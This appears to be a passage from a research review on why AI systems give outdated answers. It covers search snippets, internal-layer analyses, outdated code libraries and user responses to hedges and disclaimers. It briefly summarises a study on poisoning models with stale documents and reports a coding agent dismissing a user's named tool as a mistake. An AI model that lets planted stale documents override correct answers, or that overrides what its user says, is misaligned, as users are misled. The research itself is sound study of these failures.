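Sports snippets often contained a contradiction. The new club appeared in the snippets for 72% of the transfers and the old club for 70%, so both must have appeared for many transfers. When the open models answered sports questions from snippets alone, 20.2% of their answers were stale, compared with 2.1% when they cited a page they had opened. For drug labels, the snippets contained the new clause for only 8% of the facts and the old position for none, so a model usually had to open the label to find anything useful.

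Across all subjects and all seven configurations, answers were stale 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% of the time when it cited an opened page. If opening the page caused the whole difference, it would add about 0.2 points per question overall and 0.7 in sports under the earlier scoring, which takes 3 points off for a wrong answer.

The true benefit is probably smaller, because some of the difference reflects which models skip pages. Most of the answers based on snippets came from Gemma and Qwen, and Qwen3 8B was also the least accurate model on open questions. Ordinary conversations may contain more errors than the study found, because most of its prompts required a fixed answer line that allowed "cannot verify". In a separate test without search, adding this line reduced the share of false claims that Luna accepted by 17.5 points.

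### Citations that contradict the answer

When a model gave a stale answer to an open question that asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations pointed to pages that contradicted the answer. A user who opened one of those pages could have found the mistake. For current answers, 6 of 694 citations pointed to contradicting pages.

The PayPal answer belongs with the other six, where the cited page did not contradict the stale answer. These citations are harder to catch because the reader has to notice that the page itself is old.

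Prompts on which Luna had given a stale answer with OpenAI's search also led to stale answers more often with the stored results. Across the seven configurations, 12 of 93 later attempts at these prompts (13%) gave a stale answer, compared with 61 of 1,215 (5%) for prompts Luna had answered correctly. Some facts are evidently harder for many models, perhaps because the web still contains so many old pages about them.

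### Giving the model the page

The strongest evidence that reading matters comes from an experiment with 50 false claims, each naming an athlete's former club. The researchers compared how often three models accepted the claims when they had to find the athlete's Wikipedia page in a list of results with how often they did so when the page was already in the prompt.

| Model | No evidence | List of search results | Page in the prompt |
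|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma opened no page in any of its 14 failures, and none of those failures occurred when it was given the correct page. Qwen did worse with search results than with no evidence, and it accepted eight false claims even when given the correct page. Only about four of the ten pages in each list could be opened, which may have limited gpt-oss and Qwen but not Gemma, which never tried to open one.

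Long pages may also make a model lose track of the question, because it reads the question first and then thousands of words of web text. To test this, Walters and colleagues reran 157 failed fact-sheet checks and repeated the full prompt after each page the model opened. This corrected 41 of them, or 26%. Gemma without reasoning corrected only 1 of 22, probably because it rarely opens a page, so the prompt was rarely repeated. The researchers reran only failures, so some of the corrections may be due to chance, and the test can't show whether repeating the prompt would turn right answers into wrong ones.

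### Two answers inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, researchers can convert the model's internal numbers into scores for possible next words, roughly as if it had to answer at that point. The simplest method is called the logit lens. Walters and colleagues used it to track the scores for a player's old and new clubs through the layers of three open models.

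Each prompt began with a short fact sheet that named the old club and ended where the model had to name the player's club. A second version also included the player's current Wikipedia page. The table shows how much adding the page changed each club's score, averaged over the upper third of the layers. The scales differ between models, so only figures for the same model are comparable.

| Model | Final answer | Cases | New club's score | Old club's score |
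|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | New club | 62 | +19.0 | −21.2 |
| | Old club | 9 | +5.7 | −0.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | New club | 23 | +2.3 | −2.4 |
| | Old club | 34 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | New club | 40 | +9.5 | −7.4 |
| | Old club | 13 | +3.4 | −2.4 |

When a model still gave the old answer, the page had raised the new club's score but hadn't lowered the old club's score enough for the new one to win. In Qwen and gpt-oss, the new club was typically ahead for part of the upper layers in these failures, and the old one overtook it near the end. In Gemma, the old club stayed ahead throughout.

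The researchers emphasise that the models don't suppress the old answer enough. This is very clear in Gemma, but in the other two models, suppression of the old answer and promotion of the new one both shrank to about a third of their normal size. A second method, the Jacobian lens, gives the explanation more support, because it showed suppression weakening more than promotion in all three models.

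These readings show what accompanies a wrong answer but can't establish what causes it. To test a cause, the researchers would have had to change the internal activity and see whether the answer changed. The prompts also stated the old club as fact, so the old answer may come from the prompt as well as from training. With this wording, gpt-oss-20b kept the old club in 34 of 57 cases, although in the earlier experiment it had accepted only 1 of 50 false claims when given the page.

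Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, intervened in this way on a related problem. They gave two large open models an old document and a statement of today's date, which was set either before or after the document stopped applying. They then copied the model's internal activity at today's date from prompts where the document still applied into prompts where it no longer did, and the preference for the old answer largely returned. Copying the activity at the document's publication date instead had almost no effect. The experiment used at most 20 multiple-choice items per model, but it shows that a model's processing of today's date can change its answer.

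### Outdated software

These errors are hard to notice in software because outdated code often still runs. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) point out in *LibEvoBench* that a coding assistant looks up documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. If it remembers an old function that still works, nothing prompts it to check.

A model's training data usually doesn't cover the model itself, because its developer releases it after the cutoff. Schmid and McDonald (2026) describe this problem at Google in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, where models write outdated code when asked for programs that use Gemini. They gave several Gemini models 117 such tasks and counted a task as failed if the code used an old software development kit (SDK), the library that connects a program to Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each passed 6.8% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.1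 Pro passed 28%.

The engineers then added a "skill", a short set of instructions that lists the current models and SDKs and links to the documentation. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed at least 95% of the tasks in every category. Google's *Improve coding agents’ performance with Gemini API Docs MCP and Agent Skills* reports a 96.3% pass rate when the skill was combined with live access to the documentation. Users have to update the skill themselves, and Schmid and McDonald warn that outdated copies could eventually do more harm than good.

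Some choices of outdated software versions have little to do with the cutoff. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to state a version for each library they used. The models' choices clustered around releases 9 to 31 months older than their cutoffs. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks included a version with a publicly catalogued security flaw. In 72% to 91% of cases, the flaw was public before the model's cutoff, so the warning could have been in its training data. But the training data probably also contained years of tutorials that used the old version.

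Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes the same preference in tests of a replacement for the tool that sets up new SharePoint projects. The coding agent ignored the new tool and wrote the old command from memory. When the testers named the new tool, the agent treated the name as imprecise wording and used the old tool anyway. This is similar to how Gemini 3 rejected the date, since both models treated unfamiliar information as a user's mistake.

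### Naming a version or supplying the documentation

Telling a model which library version to use often isn't enough. Cipollone and colleagues tested models on functions from three widely used Python libraries. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on those that hadn't. Adding the version number to the prompt made no measurable difference, while adding relevant documentation improved the models' choice of function by 10 to 20 points. The models had no tools and no time to reason, so a full coding agent may do better.

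Many errors remain even when models are given documentation, at least with older and smaller models. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang et al., 2026) tested 11 such models on 270 library changes. About 43% of their programs ran when the models had only a short description of the change, and about 66% ran when they had full documentation. Asking the models to reason through the change or check their code against the documentation added about 11 percentage points.

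An assistant can also write code that is too new. Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, asked models for programs in three versions of Qiskit, a library for quantum computing. When asked for version 1.3, from November 2024, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex tool wrote programs that passed 25% of the time on that version and 69% of the time on the newer version 2.0. The test counted warnings about outdated functions as failures, which may explain part of the low score on 1.3. But a user whose project depends on 1.3 needs code for that version, so the latest documentation may be the wrong source.

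Wang and colleagues found that written instructions to be careful made no meaningful difference to whether models chose safe library versions, but supplying version constraints from outside the model substantially reduced the number of flaws. A coding tool can supply these constraints by looking up the current release in the library's official index.

### Putting the current year in the query

To keep models from searching for the wrong year, some coding tools put the current month or year in the description of their search function and tell the model to use it. A model asked for the latest React documentation should then include the current year in its query.

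The wording of such an instruction matters. chat-ui's *Fix MCP search tools using outdated dates in date-range parameters* describes a bug in an open-source chat interface whose prompt told models to use the actual year for past events, "not today's year". Models took this as a ban on using the current year and filled in the search tool's date filters with old dates. These filters exclude the newest pages from the search results.

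The developers replaced the phrase with separate instructions for past events and current topics. They also added the full date in a format that search tools accept, and told models to end any date range on today's date unless the user wants something else. They didn't report how often the error occurred before or after the change.

### Better habits for using search results

**Opening the page** is most useful when snippets disagree or when the question contains a name that may be out of date. The experiment with the 50 athletes supports this habit, though it gave models the page instead of instructing them to open it. Opening the page wouldn't necessarily have fixed the PayPal answer, since the cited article was consistent with the claim.

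Besides checking the date, an assistant should look for whatever replaced the page, a repeal or an end date, and note it before answering. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 pieces of official guidance that had since changed and asked models about each as if on a day before the change and on a day after it. Given only the date, the models seldom changed their answers. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The researchers supplied this information, so they didn't test whether a model can find it.

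**Assistants should prefer the later source if it answers the same question.** Ahmed and colleagues also ranked documents by relevance and date before giving them to a model. With this ranking, outdated documents overturned fewer right answers, a drop of 4.6 to 10 percentage points. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could make the ranking favour the outdated document.

The newest page can also be about something slightly different. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, give the example of a question about who has won the most Album of the Year awards. A recent page about Taylor Swift's record looks like an update, but it covers only artists. They tested GPT-5.4 mini on 144 questions with different sets of documents:

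| Documents given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the correct evidence | 71% |
| Plus outdated pages | 65% |
| Plus outdated pages and pages that don't fit the question | 56% |
| Plus fabricated pages and old claims with new dates | 43% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34% |

The four sets with misleading pages had a similar number of documents, so the differences between them come mainly from their content. Always choosing the newest page would deal with most of the outdated pages but fail on many of the others.

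**Judging each document before answering can help.** Hu and colleagues had models first discard documents that were irrelevant or unreliable, or that didn't meet the question's requirements. This raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 43% to 58% when fabricated pages were present and web addresses were visible. It lowered the model's score slightly when there were only natural distractions, and it made the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash's results with fabricated pages much worse. The step is therefore worth adding for capable models that search the open web, where they may find false pages.

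**As a final step, an assistant could compare its answer with the page it cites.** None of these studies tested this, but the citation figures suggest that it would work well. In the answers to the sourced open questions, 33 citations contradicted the answer they were attached to, and 27 of those belonged to stale answers. The check would miss a case like PayPal's, where the old page agrees with the old answer. The assistant would then need to search again for who runs the company, without suggesting a name in the query.

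## What warnings about outdated knowledge do to the people who read them

An assistant that answers from memory can warn the user that the answer may be out of date. The warning helps only if the user then does something different, such as checking the answer. Researchers have tested several kinds of warning on people since 2023, but the experiments described here all used warnings about error in general, not about a training cutoff.

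### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer unaided, and they could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four.

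One group saw answers that never expressed doubt. For a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". For a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems...". The researchers picked the hedged answers at random, so a hedge did not indicate which answers were wrong.

| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Relied on their own web search |
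|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% | 19% |
| First-person hedge on half | 75% | 73% | 27% |
| Impersonal hedge on half | 78% | 68% | 23% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% | 93% |

(For the group without AI answers, the first column shows how often people reached the AI's answer on their own.)

The first-person hedge significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects that could be due to chance, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly on either measure. On the individual answers that carried a hedge, the impersonal wording lowered agreement by 14 points, compared with 6 for the first-person wording. So there is only weak evidence that "my knowledge ends in May" works better than "this information may be outdated". The first-person wording also made people less willing to use the system.

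Hedges can also lead people to reject correct answers. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised the share of participants who answered correctly from 44% to 52%. When the AI was right, it lowered the share from 92% to 89%. On those figures, a first-person hedge improves accuracy only if the AI's answer has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43%. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that an assistant should not hedge every answer.

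People rely less on an answer when its wording expresses more doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people would rely on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Kim's participants saw a full answer with links after the hedge, which may be why the hedge changed their behaviour much less. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a short caveat above three fluent paragraphs may lose much of its effect.

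### The line under the chat box

ChatGPT has long shown a disclaimer under its input box. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* quotes one version: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." This disclaimer doesn't mention a date, so users who read it learn that the assistant can make mistakes but not that recent changes are a likely cause.

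Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a similar warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. They switched diagnoses 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. Because the students had already committed to a diagnosis and mostly ignored the advice, the warning could do little to reduce their reliance on it. Someone who asks for a minister's name usually has no answer of their own beforehand. The trial was also too small to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

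*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer and two other interventions with 400 people doing logic puzzles and estimation tasks. The interventions made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally did not make them better at choosing when to follow advice. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this and other research and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising.

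People may also stop noticing a warning that they see every day. This effect, called habituation, is a common argument against repeated caveats, but there is hardly any direct evidence for it with AI assistants. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short texts with a disclaimer in various positions or none at all. The disclaimer's position did not significantly affect how much people thought it had influenced them. But participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, so the ratings don't mean much. Each person also saw only about ten texts, too few to show what months of repetition would do. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more, whereas a developer would want a caveat to make them more cautious.

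### Who checks, and where they look

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record which pages 199 people opened while answering six factual questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time, and a button that opened a Google search. 82 people opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool on every question, while 63 never opened one.

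The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers. People who generally trusted chatbots checked less, and each person tended to behave the same way on every question. But people were somewhat more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. A warning that gives a reason to doubt a specific answer, such as "this post may have changed hands since May", could therefore work better than a reminder that chatbots make mistakes.

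People who checked answers rarely used the chatbot's own links, which made up only 1% of the non-AI pages they opened. People used links more in other experiments. Kim's participants clicked one on roughly a third of questions. Sohn, Hong and Park's 2025 pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, found that adding "I'm not sure" raised source checking from 30% to 70%, but it tested only six people. The rates probably depend on how prominent the links are and whether a search button sits beside them. Low use of links means that few readers would notice when the citations under a stale answer contradict it, as Walters and colleagues found some did.

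Checking doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In Yazan's experiment, people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, probably because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results conflict. One answer went out of date after the experiment, when the sources changed the country with the most forest per person from Suriname to Guyana.

More detail about uncertainty can discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical answers with different displays of the model's uncertainty. A single score for the whole answer did not significantly change agreement or accuracy. A diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning reduced link clicks from 56% to 32% and web searches from 34% to 25%, without improving accuracy. The researchers suggest that participants judged reliability from the diagram instead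 of looking elsewhere. A paragraph from an assistant about its training data could have the same effect.

### Three warnings on one question

In the earlier example, Berg replaced Dahl as prime minister in September 2026, but the assistant's knowledge ends in May. The table compares three ways of warning a user who gets the old answer. It also includes the symbol for gold, a fact that needs no warning, for comparison.

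| Form of warning | Who is prime minister? | What is the symbol for gold? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "Dahl", above a line saying that the assistant can make mistakes | "Au", above the same line |
| Caveat on every answer | "Dahl, but my knowledge may be out of date" | "Au, but my knowledge may be out of date" |
| Dated statement where the fact could have changed | "Dahl, as of May 2026; this may have changed since" | "Au" |

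The standing disclaimer takes no effort and covers errors the assistant can't foresee, but it gives the user no particular reason to doubt Dahl. The caveat on every answer mentions the right problem but is irrelevant to most answers.

The dated statement also helps the user judge whether the answer is still right. Someone who remembers an election in September can tell that the answer is probably stale, while someone who knows the government hasn't changed can safely keep it. "I'm not sure" only lowers confidence, whether the answer is right or wrong. This matters because the risk of a wrong answer is often below the 26% at which a hedge started to help Kim's participants. The earlier estimate for Claude Opus 5 and a post that changes hands every five years was 8%.

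The evidence therefore favours the dated statement, though only indirectly. Anthropic's rule that Claude should mention its cutoff only when relevant is consistent with this. To test it properly, researchers would have to ask people who holds various offices, some of which had changed hands since the cutoff, and compare the three forms over several weeks.

An assistant that warns selectively has to recognise which facts could have changed, and users may take the absence of a warning as a guarantee. Kim's results offer some reassurance on the second point, because seeing hedges elsewhere did not make people more trusting of unhedged answers. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, 44% of the group that saw first-person hedges and 33% of the group that saw impersonal ones still answered correctly, compared with 33% of the group that never saw a hedge. But half of the answers had hedges, and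 a rarer warning might work differently.

The developer has to supply the date in the statement, because models often misreport their own cutoffs, as Pęzik and colleagues found. If the developer publishes no date, the model's release date is at least an upper limit on the cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

### Whose job it is to check

One view is that users should learn that assistants can be out of date, as they have learned that printed guidebooks can be. Wired took roughly this position after ChatGPT denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured. No assistant can know everything, and only the user knows whether a wrong name would matter little, as in a pub quiz, or a lot, as in a visa application. Courts have applied a similar standard to professionals. Blanchard and colleagues cite cases in which judges penalised lawyers for filing AI-invented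 citations that they should have verified.

Nobody seems to have published a survey of how many users know that a model has a cutoff. *Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of people using language models to deal with disinformation, lists the cutoff among the obstacles to using them effectively, so some users do run into it. General knowledge about chatbots seems to help. In Yazan's experiment, people more familiar with AI terms did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they were not significantly more likely to check.

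Even extensive training leaves people vulnerable to bad AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. But the course didn't remove the problem, and most users of an assistant will never take one.

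The opposing view, which the Tow Center shares, is that an assistant that can search should not leave the checking to users. Users reasonably expect an answer, and the company behind the assistant has often encouraged them to. Someone who believes Perplexity's advertising, for example, has little reason to check. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The ruling concerned a company's own service, not a general assistant, but it shows that customers aren't always at fault for relying on an error they could have checked.

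Handing the task back to users also takes up their time. Kim's participants without AI answers, nearly all of whom searched, took about 1.6 minutes per question. At the $15 an hour the researchers aimed to pay, that time is worth about 39 cents, while Kale estimated that an assistant's search costs about a cent in fees. Looking up a prime minister is quicker than answering a hard medical question, but many users won't search at all.

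The second view is stronger whenever search is available. The assistant should look up Berg, and the user should still check before relying on the answer for something serious, because searches fail too.

### When the assistant cannot search

When an assistant can't search, the most useful thing it can add to its dated answer is a specific place to check. For the prime minister, it could write, "Dahl held the post as of May 2026. The government's website lists the current cabinet, where you can check the name and date of appointment."

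Telling users to "search the web" is much weaker advice than naming a suitable source, because it leaves them to choose among the results. Yazan and colleagues cite five earlier experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. Naming a suitable source avoids some of that risk. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Nobody has tested whether naming a source without a link works as well.

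The assistant should generally name the institution and the page to look for, and leave out the full web address unless it has good reason to trust the address. A model without search can't confirm that an address still works. The chatbots in Yazan's study sometimes produced broken links even with search on, and the researchers had to regenerate answers until every link worked.

The best source depends on the question. For a medicine, it is the current product label. For a software library, it is the official package index, where the user should look for the latest version that suits their project. For a workplace lead limit, it is the safety regulator's current rules, and the user should check when the limit took effect.

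Telling users what to look for helps them spot an old page. The PayPal article that misled GPT-5.6 Luna would also mislead a person who searched for the former chief executive's name and stopped at the first page that listed that person in the role. The assistant can suggest searching for the job title instead, such as "PayPal chief executive", and checking the date on the page.

If a user asks about an event the model has no record of, the assistant has no older answer to give with a date attached. It can state its training cutoff, without confirming or denying the story, and suggest looking for reports from two established news agencies.
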